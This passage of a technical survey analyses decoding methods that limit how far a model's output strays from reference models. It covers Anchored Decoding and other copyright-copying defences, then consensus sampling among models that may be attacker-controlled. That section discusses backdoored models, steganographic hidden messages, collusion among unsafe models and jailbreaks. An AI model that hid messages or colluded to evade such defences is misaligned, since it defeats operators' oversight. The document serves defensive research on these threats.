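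$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*_t\,\|\,p_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p^*_t\,\|\,q_t)\le k_t.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a weight $\lambda$ and set the derivative to zero. This gives $(1+\lambda)\ln p^*_t=\ln p_t+\lambda\ln q_t+\text{constant}$. With $\beta=1/(1+\lambda)$, the solution is a weighted geometric mean:

$$p^*_t(y)=\frac{p_t(y)^{\beta}\,q_t(y)^{1-\beta}}{Z_t},$$

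where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the generator's own distribution already fits the allowance, $\beta$ is 1 and the program uses it unchanged. If the allowance is zero, $\beta$ is 0 and the token comes from the reference. In between, the divergence rises steadily with $\beta$, so a numerical solver quickly finds the value that uses up the allowance.

Suppose the prompt comes from a novel the generator has memorised, the next word in the novel is "chimed", and the vocabulary has only three words. The generator gives "chimed" a probability of 0.90, and the reference gives it 0.10.

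| Allowance (nats) | $\beta$ | chimed | stopped | ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 1.76 or more (generator) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With an allowance of 0.5 nats, the memorised word is nearly five times as likely as under the reference, a log-likelihood ratio of 1.6 nats. The step uses only 0.5 nats because "stopped" and "ticked" are less likely than under the reference, and their negative log ratios bring the average down. A system can therefore write the memorised word even when that word's own log ratio is well above the allowance.

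### Adding up the steps

The chain rule for KL divergence turns the limits on single tokens into a limit on the whole reply:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p^*_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big].$$

If the sum in the brackets is at most $K$ for every reply the system could write, so is its average. The simplest plan gives each token the same allowance $k=K/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length. But the two models agree closely on many tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, and an equal allowance wastes budget there. He and colleagues let the program save what it does not spend. For the $n$th token the allowance is

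$$\max\big(0,\;nk-\text{nats spent so far}-\text{prefix debt}\big).$$

With $k=1$ and no debt, a program that spends 0.2 nats on each of the first three tokens can spend up to 3.4 on the fourth.

The prefix debt keeps the output closer to the reference when the prompt looks memorised. For each token in the prompt, the program computes the log-likelihood ratio between generator and reference, then averages the five largest, counting negative ones as zero. If the average is 6 nats and $k=1$, the first six tokens of the reply come straight from the reference. The debt only reduces the budget, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

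He et al. based this rule on tests with 180 extracts from protected books, 180 requests for biographies and 180 recent story prompts from Reddit. The divergence between the models had more extreme peaks on the book extracts, and copying usually began within the first few tokens of a reply.

### CP-Fuse and TokenSwap

He and colleagues compare their method with two others that combine models token by token. CP-Fuse, by Abad and colleagues, addresses the failure of token-by-token CP-Δ, which forgets at each step how improbable the text so far was under one of the models. CP-Fuse keeps a running total for each of its two models $q^{(1)}$ and $q^{(2)}$. It chooses the next-token distribution $p^*_t$ that makes the larger of these two quantities as small as possible:

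$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*_t\,\|\,q^{(i)}_t)+\ln\frac{p^*(y_{<t}\mid x)}{q^{(i)}(y_{<t}\mid x)},\qquad i=1,2.$$

The second term grows when the text so far is improbable under model $i$. After a few words that only the first model has memorised, the second model's total is larger, so the next-token distribution moves towards the second model's. An earlier version of the work, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), reports that the text stays about equally likely under both models throughout. CP-Fuse has no adjustable budget and was designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data.

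TokenSwap, which Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi introduced in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), relies on small models memorising less than large ones. It replaces the large model's probabilities for a fixed list of 110 common words, such as "the" and "because", with those of a small model, rescaled so that the listed words keep the same total probability. The probabilities of all other words stay the same. A recitation tends to break off when the small model picks a different common word. The list works only for English, and the method cannot interrupt a passage that avoids the listed words.

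### TinyComma and the byte-level version

Anchored Decoding needs two models with the same vocabulary, since it multiplies their probabilities token by token. Few models trained on openly licensed text share a vocabulary with a popular generator. He et al. therefore trained one, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It has 1.8 billion parameters and uses the vocabulary of Llama 3.1.

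For other pairs they use ByteSampler, an existing procedure that converts a model's next-token probabilities into probabilities for each of the 256 possible next bytes. For each byte, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens that would continue the text with that byte. The optimisation and the banking rule then work as before. An English token is about four bytes long, so they allow 800 bytes where they would allow 200 tokens. The same $k$ therefore gives four times the total budget, so results for a given $k$ are not comparable between the two versions.

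### Copying, fluency and factual accuracy

The experiments pair each of two reference models, TinyComma and the larger Comma 7B, with three generators: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. To measure copying, the researchers prompted each system with extracts from 16 protected novels and compared its output with the real continuations on six measures of overlap. They then calculated the share of the gap between generator and reference that each method closed, and called 75 per cent or more "high protection". For fluency, a language model graded the continuations from 1 to 5. For factuality, the systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and the score was the share of statements that a language model judged to be supported by web search results.

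The table gives each method's best factuality and fluency among settings with high protection.

| Reference and generator | Reference alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
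| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
| TinyComma, Llama 4 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 4 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.37 / 4.30 | below 75% | 0.56 / 4.46 |

Anchored Decoding does best in every row. The first row is the most impressive. Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.52 and 4.04 with no protection, so Anchored Decoding removed most of the copying without measurably worsening either score. The Llama 3.1 rows are also the best evidence on copying, since the other two generators copied much less to begin with. The detailed results for the last pair repeat those for the pair above it, including the scores of the wrong reference model, so the last pair's figures are hard to check.

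The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which was not meant to balance a strong model against one that knows few facts. Such a pairing makes the output less informed. The comparison may also understate how well blocklists work. MemFree, a method that blocks any token completing a listed sequence of words, did poorly, but its list came from the single passage that a search tool retrieved for each prompt. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) gave MemFree the protected works instead. The share of words copied in long, nearly exact stretches fell from 42 per cent to 2, and the blocklist did not interfere with any of 850 ordinary prompts. A company with a complete list of the works it must protect may prefer this simpler tool, though it does not protect works missing from the list.

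Full results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B show how the allowance trades copying against quality:

| $k$ per token | Longest copied run (words) | Outputs with high overlap | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 1.7 | 0% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0% | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0% | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0% | 0.43 | 3.77 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 0% | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.9% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
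| 5 | 3.5 | 4.3% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 9.9% | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| Generator alone | 10.7 | 23.0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |

The headline scores come from $k=5$, where about one output in 23 still overlaps heavily with the novel. An operator who cares about copying would probably choose $k=1.5$, which removes over 99 per cent of the gap with little loss of quality. At that setting, the system solved 48.8 per cent of the programming problems in a standard test, compared with 50.6 per cent for the generator and 1.8 per cent for the reference. It matched the generator on a question-answering test, and its summaries were slightly worse.

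Low values of $k$ reduce accuracy most for rare facts, because a divergence between the models can reflect either memorised prose or knowledge that the reference lacks. Asked about the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma described an American man. With $k=0.5$ the system described a woman born in Los Angeles, and with $k=1$ it got her nationality right. As $k$ rose, factuality across the biographies recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

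He and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn. Results got worse when they:

- gave every token the same allowance, with no banking;
- let the program follow the generator until the whole budget was gone, then switch to the reference;
- switched between the two models at each token instead of blending them;
- dropped the prefix debt, or averaged it over the whole prompt.

The number of prompt tokens in the debt average made little difference.

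Running both models added little overhead. The token-level system generated text about 1.1 times slower than Llama 3.1 70B alone and did 2.6 per cent more arithmetic, because TinyComma is small. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap were 1.3 times slower. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, nearly all of it spent computing the prefix debt. Without the debt, it took 0.19 seconds to produce its first byte and was 1.2 times slower.

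### Why it works on novels

Measurements by Vijayavallabh help to explain why quality recovers at a lower allowance than copying does. With TinyComma as the reference, following the generator through ordinary text used about 0.86 nats per token. Reciting a protected passage uses far more, because TinyComma's median log-likelihood for 758 passages of 64 tokens was −204.8 nats, or 3.2 nats of improbability per token. An allowance between those two rates leaves most ordinary writing unchanged but soon runs out during a recitation. At $k=3$, the budget constrained only 3.3 per cent of steps on ordinary prompts.

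Vijayavallabh also tested nine pairs in which the generator had been fine-tuned to memorise protected passages. Copying began when $k$ reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the reference's improbability per token. In He and colleagues' tests, $k=5$ removed about 80 per cent of the gap, although by that measure it should give little protection to a typical passage. A likely reason is that little budget has accumulated in the first few tokens, and the prefix debt reduces it further. Given the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, the system ended the sentence where TinyComma did at every setting from $k=1$ to $k=10$, and never returned to the book. At $k=15$ it produced the same text as the unprotected generator, including the copied lines.

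### What a limit on the average allows

Anchored Decoding reduced copying in experiments, but its main version does not guarantee the event bound from the opening section, $2^k q(E\mid x)$. That bound requires a limit on the maximum divergence, and the main version limits only the KL divergence.

A weaker event bound still follows. Let $E$ be a set of outputs, such as all those that contain a certain passage, and write $a=p^*(E)$ and $b=q(E)$ for its probabilities under the finished system and the reference. Recording only whether an output is in $E$ cannot increase the KL divergence, so

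$$a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\le K.$$

Separating the terms gives

$$a\ln\frac1b+(1-a)\ln\frac{1}{1-b}-h(a)\le K,$$

where $h(a)=-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice and never exceeds $\ln 2$. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves

$$p^*(E)\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln\big(1/q(E)\big)}.$$

Unlike the KL bound of Vyas and colleagues, this bound needs no assumption about how the log-likelihood ratios vary, but it shrinks very slowly as $q(E)$ falls. For example, a 94-token passage from a protected novel typically has a $q(E)$ of about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$, under TinyComma. For such a passage, a budget of 20 nats limits the system's probability of producing it to 0.07, and a budget of 200 nats limits it to 0.67.

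These limits are close to the true worst case. A system that recites the passage two-thirds of the time and otherwise samples from the reference's other outputs would have a KL divergence of 199.4 nats from the reference, so it would satisfy a budget of 200.

He and colleagues also derive a version that limits the maximum divergence. It sets each token's probability to

$$p^*_t(y)=\min\big\{c\,p_t(y),\;e^{k_t}q_t(y)\big\},$$

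with $c$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-word example, an allowance of 0.5 nats caps "chimed" at $e^{0.5}\times0.10=0.16$, where the KL version gave it 0.49. The other two words get 0.42 each. The event bound is then $e^{K}q(E)$. The table compares the two guarantees for the same passage and a 200-token maximum.

| $k$ | $K$ (nats) | Limit with KL divergence | Limit with maximum divergence |
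|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.07 | $10^{-122}$ |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.34 | $10^{-87}$ |
| 1 | 200 | 0.67 | $10^{-43}$ |
| 1.5 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Below 300 nats, the worst-case guarantee is far stronger than the KL guarantee, but neither guarantees anything from 300 nats up. Vijayavallabh proves that this threshold is the same for the whole family of divergences that includes both. The headline result used a budget of 1,000 nats, and the byte-level results that can be matched to a setting used between 800 and 1,600. At the median rate, a budget of 1,000 nats rules anything out only for passages longer than 310 tokens, and the replies had at most 200. The only budget in the table that makes copying unlikely under the KL guarantee is 20 nats, where factuality was 0.10 and fluency 3.14, barely better than TinyComma alone.

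The banking rule gives a better limit at the start of a reply, since the system can never use more than $nk$ nats on the first $n$ tokens. At $k=3$, it can use only 150 nats on a 50-token passage that opens the reply. The passage's median improbability is 159.8, so the limit is 0.94. Vijayavallabh counts the full 600 nats against this passage and therefore concludes that the guarantee is empty. The limit is 0.47 at $k=1.5$, but at $k=5$ there is still no protection, and the system can use everything it has saved on a passage later in the reply.

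He and colleagues prefer the KL version because they consider a worst-case criterion too restrictive, given that courts judge overall similarity and not single words. That is a good reason to tolerate one surprising word, but it doesn't justify letting the model recite the whole passage in two replies out of three, which the same limit permits. In their comparison, the worst-case version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factuality.

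It is less clear whether the worst-case version is useful at budgets small enough to be meaningful. Vijayavallabh tested a close variant with a total budget of 83 nats, and its outputs, as judged by a language model, were not reliably better than those of the reference model alone. The KL version at $k=0.5$ did no better in that test, although He and colleagues had measured clear gains at the same setting. The sampling method explains at least part of the difference, because Vijayavallabh also found a gain when using He and colleagues' temperature and repetition penalty.

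Vijayavallabh's alternative is to draw $n$ complete replies from the reference and return the one that ranks highest under any chosen scoring rule. No reply can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference, so choosing among 64 drafts adds at most $\ln 64=4.16$ nats of divergence, regardless of length. The method doesn't use the generator, so it cannot answer questions that the reference never gets right. On a trivia test it scored 0.19, against 0.62 for Anchored Decoding at $k=20$, a setting that leaves the generator effectively unconstrained.

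All these limits apply to a single reply. Each new prompt gets a new budget, so Cohen's objection that a user can extract a text piece by piece applies here too.

### Uses beyond copyright

He and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could keep a chatbot within a domain or policy, prevent leaks of private information, make generated code safer, or restrict image generators, but they tested none of these uses. Their three additional experiments all concern copyright. They covered copying from 560 *New York Times* articles, a generator trained to follow instructions, and the reuse of characters from novels in new stories. Anchored Decoding had the best trade-off in each.

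The results may not carry over to harmful advice, which can be worded in many more ways than a recited passage, so its total probability under the reference can be far higher. Suppose a reference model gives harmful advice once in a million replies to some prompt. Then $\ln(1/q(E))$ is 13.8 nats, and any larger budget permits the system to give such advice every time, under either kind of divergence. The smallest budget in He and colleagues' main experiments was 20 nats.

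## Consensus sampling: several models when none is known to be safe

Every method so far needs a reference model that somebody trusts in advance, usually because they controlled its training data. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) drops this requirement. It starts with several models. Some are safe, the rest may be under an attacker's control, and nobody knows which are which. The algorithm either returns a reply from one of the models or abstains.

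Consensus sampling is meant for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A program can hide a security hole, and a picture of a cat can carry a secret message (steganography). Cryptographers have proved that some of these are impossible for any inspector, however intelligent, to detect reliably. But a safe model would produce the sabotaged program or picture only by accident, so it gives that output a tiny probability, which software can compute.

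The algorithm also discards good replies that only one model would write. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the only model to write a brilliant reply could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that looked well designed when an American standards agency adopted it but turned out to contain a backdoor.

### Why a mixture fails and a median helps

Suppose a user asks three models for a program that generates passwords, and only three programs are possible. Two are sound, and the third has a hidden flaw that makes its passwords predictable.

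| Program | Model 1 (safe) | Model 2 (safe) | Model 3 (unsafe) | Mixture | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound A | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
| Sound B | 0.399 | 0.699 | 0.050 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.301 | 0.001 |

The simplest way to combine the models is to pick one at random and use its reply. This mixture returns the flawed program 30 per cent of the time. One bad model among $n$ contributes $1/n$ of its own risk to the mixture, however safe the others are.

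The median is the middle of the three probabilities for each program. Model 3 cannot raise it above the higher of the two safe models' probabilities. The medians add up to 0.7, and after rescaling them to add up to 1, the flawed program has a probability of 0.14 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a majority of the models is safe, this distribution's probability of harm is at most the sum of the safe models' own probabilities of harm, divided by those models' overlap. The overlap is the same sum of smallest probabilities as in CP-Δ. Here the limit is $0.002/0.7$, or 0.29 per cent.

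However, nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution when the outputs are long texts. An operator also can't compute the overlap without knowing which models are safe, so they wouldn't notice when the limit became useless.

### The sampling rule

Consensus sampling avoids both problems. The operator chooses $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, and $R$, the maximum number of tries. For each prompt, a program follows these steps:

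1. Pick one of the $n$ models at random and draw a complete reply $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under all $n$ models and sort the results from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(n)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with probability
$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1n\sum_{i\le n}p_{(i)}(y)},$$
the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of them all.
4. Otherwise go back to step 1. After $R$ failed tries, abstain.

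With $s=2$, the two smallest probabilities for program A are 0.05 and 0.3. Their average is 0.175 and the average of all three is 0.317, so A passes 55 per cent of the time, which is the ratio of the two averages. B passes 59 per cent of the time and the flawed program passes 0.3 per cent of the time. With five tries, the system abstains on 7.7 per cent of requests and returns the flawed program on 0.23 per cent.

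Setting $s=n$ accepts everything, which gives the plain mixture. Setting $s=1$ uses only the smallest probability, as CP-Δ does.

### What the algorithm guarantees

A single try returns $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, since the denominator in step 3 cancels the probability of drawing $y$. With $R$ tries, the probability is at most $R$ times as large. Adding this up over any set $U$ of harmful outputs gives

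$$q(U)\;\le\;R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(U),$$

where $q$ is the finished system and $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$th smallest of the models' own probabilities of harm. Kalai and colleagues call this property $R$-robustness. It holds for every prompt and every set $U$, without a safe majority or any overlap. It is only useful if $s$ of the models have a risk far below $1/R$, and it assumes that an attacker cannot falsify the probabilities that the models report.

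The system stays within $\log_2 R$ bits of the average of any $s$ of the models, however long the reply is. With $R = 16$ tries, that is 4 bits. If the safe models give harmful advice once in a million replies, the system gives it at most 16 times in a million. Anchored Decoding's budgets were too large to rule out this kind of harm.

Another proof limits the influence of the unsafe models. The algorithm's output has the same distribution as if someone drew $R$ replies from the safe models alone and then let the attacker choose one of them, or none. A choice among $R+1$ options carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, so with $R=15$ each reply can leak at most 4 bits through a hidden message. The leak adds up over repeated use, so a thousand replies could leak 4,000 bits.

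The limit on abstention needs stronger assumptions. If $s$ is more than half of $n$, the probability of abstaining is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^{R},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest overlap among any $n-s+1$ of the safe models. In the password example, $\Delta=0.7$ and the limit is 11.6 per cent, compared with the true 7.7. Without a safe majority, the unsafe models can force the system to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the safe models write.

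Kalai and colleagues also prove that the algorithm achieves the best possible trade-off between abstention and risk. Let $Z$ be the chance that one try succeeds (0.4 in the example). Any system that never abstains must make some output at least $1/Z$ times as likely as it is under some group of $s$ models, and that group might be the safe one. No other rule can match the algorithm on both abstention and this worst-case factor. The result concerns worst cases given the models' probabilities, so a system that could also recognise some harmful replies might do better in practice.

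### Safe models that word things differently

Two safe models can give the same advice in different words. If one always writes "take it with food" and the other "take it at mealtimes", their overlap is zero. Smaller differences in wording add up over a long reply. Suppose a reply contains 100 independent choices between two wordings, and one model chooses the first wording 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The overlap is 0.8 for one choice but only about 0.04 for the whole reply. With three models and $s=2$, guaranteeing abstention below 5 per cent would take about 135 tries, and the risk factor would also be about 135.

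Kalai and colleagues reply that good language models adapt to what they have already written. A model continuing a text with one style of punctuation will probably keep to that style, so the differences need not compound this badly. They still regard low overlap as the main obstacle.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm on fine-tuned language models in *Defense via Consensus*. In one test, two models had learned to end their replies with a joke, but one began each reply with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, with up to 64 tries for each. Nearly every complete reply began with a prefix that the other model would almost never write, so the system lost the useful joke along with the unwanted prefix.

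In a second test, four models had learned to classify short requests to a voice assistant, and between one and three of them had also learned to give harmful medical advice. The system had 20 tries per request.

| Harmful models | $s$ | Classifications returned (of 360) | Medical answers returned (of 80) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 326 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 325 | 1 | 0 |
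| 1 | 3 | 360 | 78 | 1 |

The classifications were short and had a fixed format, so the models often agreed on them exactly. Free-form medical answers almost never passed with $s=1$. The last row is much more encouraging. The harmful model on its own gave bad advice in 39 of 80 replies, and a plain mixture of the four models would have done so about 15 per cent of the time. But the three safe models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so models from different companies would probably overlap far less.

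Narang and colleagues prefer to compare the models at each token, so the system can drop a disputed phrase and keep the rest of the reply. Taking the smallest probability for each token, as token-by-token CP-Δ does, kept the joke in 305 of 320 replies, and none had a prefix. However, this rule loses the guarantee for complete replies. In the medical test with one harmful model, it gave 8 harmful answers out of 80, while the three safe models gave between 2 and 5 each. The sample is small enough that the difference could be chance. Another version of the rule uses the original model's probability when the fine-tuned models disagree about whether to raise or lower it, and this version gave 3 harmful answers.

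They also tried to recognise when the models agreed in different words. When one model labelled its jokes "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the smallest-probability rule kept a label in only 5 of 128 replies. When they let each model's short continuations add support to similar ones from the other model, 111 replies kept a label, though matching two fixed labels is much easier than matching two paragraphs of advice.

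Kalai and colleagues suggest using the algorithm where answers are naturally constrained, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, and the classification results support this. They also propose training the large models to stay close to one small model that is too weak to hide anything, or having the large models give that small model hints. An operator could also multiply every acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1, which makes abstention rarer but loosens the guarantee by $L$ bits.

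### When the models share a flaw

A reply has a good chance of passing if $n-s+1$ models give it a high probability. That is two models out of three when $s=2$, and two out of four when $s=3$. If that many models have the same flaw, fewer than $s$ are safe and the guarantee no longer helps. For example, a token-level rule of Narang and colleagues, which required support from three models out of four, gave 1, 13 and 36 harmful answers out of 80 with one, two and three harmful models, respectively.

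Language models do share many ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agreed even when both were wrong, especially if they were accurate models or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors across GPT and Claude models, though from only 46 questions.

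Consensus sampling is therefore a poor defence against common misconceptions. It also does little against jailbreaks, because the same prompt often works on many models. In a talk on the research, Adam Kalai (2025) supposed that today's models have a 5 per cent chance of being jailbroken. With ten tries, the guarantee would then allow a 50 per cent chance. The method is better suited to stopping backdoors and hidden messages, because a safe model should almost never produce them by accident and an attacker would have to plant the same one in $n-s+1$ models.

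Choosing models with similar training increases their overlap, but it also makes them more likely to share flaws.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that consensus sampling abstains too often. They also argue that unsafe models can collude by giving safe replies very low probabilities, which lowers the acceptance rate of safe replies relative to harmful ones.

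Collusion makes the system less useful, but it cannot break the guarantee. If Model 3 in the password example puts all its probability on the flawed program, abstention rises from 7.7 to 11.6 per cent. The risk rises only from 0.23 to 0.25 per cent, still below the limit of 0.5 per cent.

Reliable Consensus Sampling keeps the first $R$ tries but replaces abstention with a fallback. The program stores every rejected reply with its acceptance probability. If all the tries fail, it takes the $s$ replies with the highest acceptance probabilities (or all $R$, if $R$ is smaller than $s$). For each of these replies, it adds up the $n-s$ *largest* probabilities the models assign to it, then returns the reply with the highest total.

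The fallback is meant to stop unsafe models from vetoing good replies, but it relies on the largest probabilities, which consensus sampling leaves out because an unsafe model can make them arbitrarily large. In the password example, the fallback chooses the flawed program whenever it is one of the two finalists, since its probability of 0.9 is the highest in the table. If the implementation stores repeated drafts separately, this happens in about 19 per cent of fallbacks. The overall risk then rises from 0.23 to 1.7 per cent, while the fallback answers the 7.7 per cent of requests on which the original method abstains.

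Cui and colleagues prove that the risk is at most $R$ times the safe models' average risk, plus $(1-Z)^R\rho$, where $\rho$ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. They treat the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as $R$ grows, but it shrinks very slowly when $Z$ is tiny, as it may be for long replies. If $Z$ is $10^{-10}$, then $(1-Z)^R$ is still 0.9999999 after 1,000 tries. Almost every reply then comes from the fallback, and the proof puts no useful limit on $\rho$. Kalai and colleagues' optimality result implies that any system that never abstains would have a worst-case factor of at least ten billion here.

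The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* used probabilities from three Qwen models to represent the safe models, and altered versions of them to simulate the unsafe ones. The "safe rate" is the share of requests answered with a safe model's reply, so abstentions lower it. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100 per cent gives the share answered by unsafe models.

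| Unsafe models | Original: safe / unsafe / abstained | Reliable version: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% / 7.8% / 71.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% / 11.7% / 72.5% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% / 15.6% / 83.0% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

Cui and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold increase in the safety rate. The new method answers every request, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe models. But the number of replies from unsafe models also roughly doubles in the first and last rows, which matters more to an operator worried about a single backdoor. The measure is also indirect, because an unsafe model can write a harmless reply and the researchers did not judge the content of any replies.

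An extension adds a feedback step for use over time. When someone later finds that a reply was harmful, the system stops using, for similar tasks, the model that gave that reply the highest probability. In simulation, this step identified an unsafe model about 90 per cent of the time. It requires someone to recognise the harm, so it cannot help with hidden messages and backdoors that nobody finds.

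## Contrastive decoding: using a weak model as a negative example

Contrastive decoding searches for text that is likely under the generator but unlikely under a deliberately weak reference model. A high ratio of generator to reference likelihood therefore counts in an output's favour, whereas it counts against an output in the methods described so far.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) to improve the quality of long texts. They call the generator the expert and the reference model the amateur. Their experts had up to 13 billion parameters and their amateurs about 100 million, and neither needed extra training. Language models of all sizes repeat themselves and drift off topic, but small ones do so more often. Text to which the amateur assigns high probability is therefore more often repetitive or generic. A fact that only the expert has learned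 has a high ratio of expert probability to amateur probability.

### The score and the plausibility cut-off

Write $p(v)$ for the expert's probability that token $v$ comes next and $q(v)$ for the amateur's. The score of a token is

$$\text{score}(v)=\begin{cases}\log_2\dfrac{p(v)}{q(v)} & \text{if } p(v)\ge\alpha\,\max_w p(w),\\[4pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition on the right is the plausibility cut-off. Li and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$, so a token qualifies only if the expert gives it at least a tenth of the probability it gives the most likely token. The token scores add up to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole text. The program searches for a text with a high total, keeping the five highest-scoring partial texts at each step.

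Suppose the text so far is "The museum opened in Leeds. It opened in" and only four tokens can follow.

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Log-likelihood ratio | Passes the cut-off (0.05)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.5 bits | yes |
| the | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.3 bits | yes |
| 1987 | 0.1999 | 0.05 | 2.0 bits | yes |
| xylophone | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 10.0 bits | no |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the expert's most likely token, would repeat the name of the town. Contrastive decoding picks "1987". Without the cut-off, it would pick "xylophone", because the expert gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the amateur gives it one a thousand times lower. Li and colleagues found a real case in which the nonsense token "NetMessage" had the highest ratio of expert to amateur probability, even though its expert probability was only $3\times10^{-9}$. When they removed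 the cut-off altogether, the output was gibberish.

The cut-off also prevents errors when the next token is easy to predict. After "unic", both models give the token that completes "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so its log ratio is almost zero and many bad tokens would score higher. With the cut-off, only the correct token qualifies.

### A ratio with no ceiling

A milder version of the score, from O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keeps more of the expert's own preferences. With a strength $\gamma$, and leaving out the cut-off, the new probability of a token is

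$$p_\gamma(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)^{\gamma}=p(v)^{1+\gamma}\,q(v)^{-\gamma}.$$

This is nearly the formula of Anchored Decoding, which blends the models as $p^{\beta}q^{1-\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, moving from the generator (the expert) towards the reference model (the amateur). Contrastive decoding sets $\beta$ above 1, which moves from the generator away from the reference. Divergence from the reference grows with $\beta$ throughout both ranges, so contrastive decoding's output distribution is further from the reference than the generator's was.

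An amateur trained only on approved text would therefore be a bad choice. In the pharmacy example from the opening section, a threshold of 1 bit blocked the tax advice, but contrastive decoding with $\gamma=1$ would raise its probability from 50 to 86 per cent if each answer is treated as a single token. The amateur has to show the behaviour the operator wants to remove, and the method doesn't limit how much more probable an output can become than it is under the amateur. The cut-off guarantees only that each token is reasonably probable under the expert.

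### The original tests

Li and colleagues gave each system the first 32 words of a news report, a Wikipedia article or a story and had it write 256 more tokens. They scored diversity (how rarely short word sequences repeat), coherence (how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt) and MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. Higher is better for all three. These are the Wikipedia results with OPT-13B as the expert and OPT-125M as the amateur:

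| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

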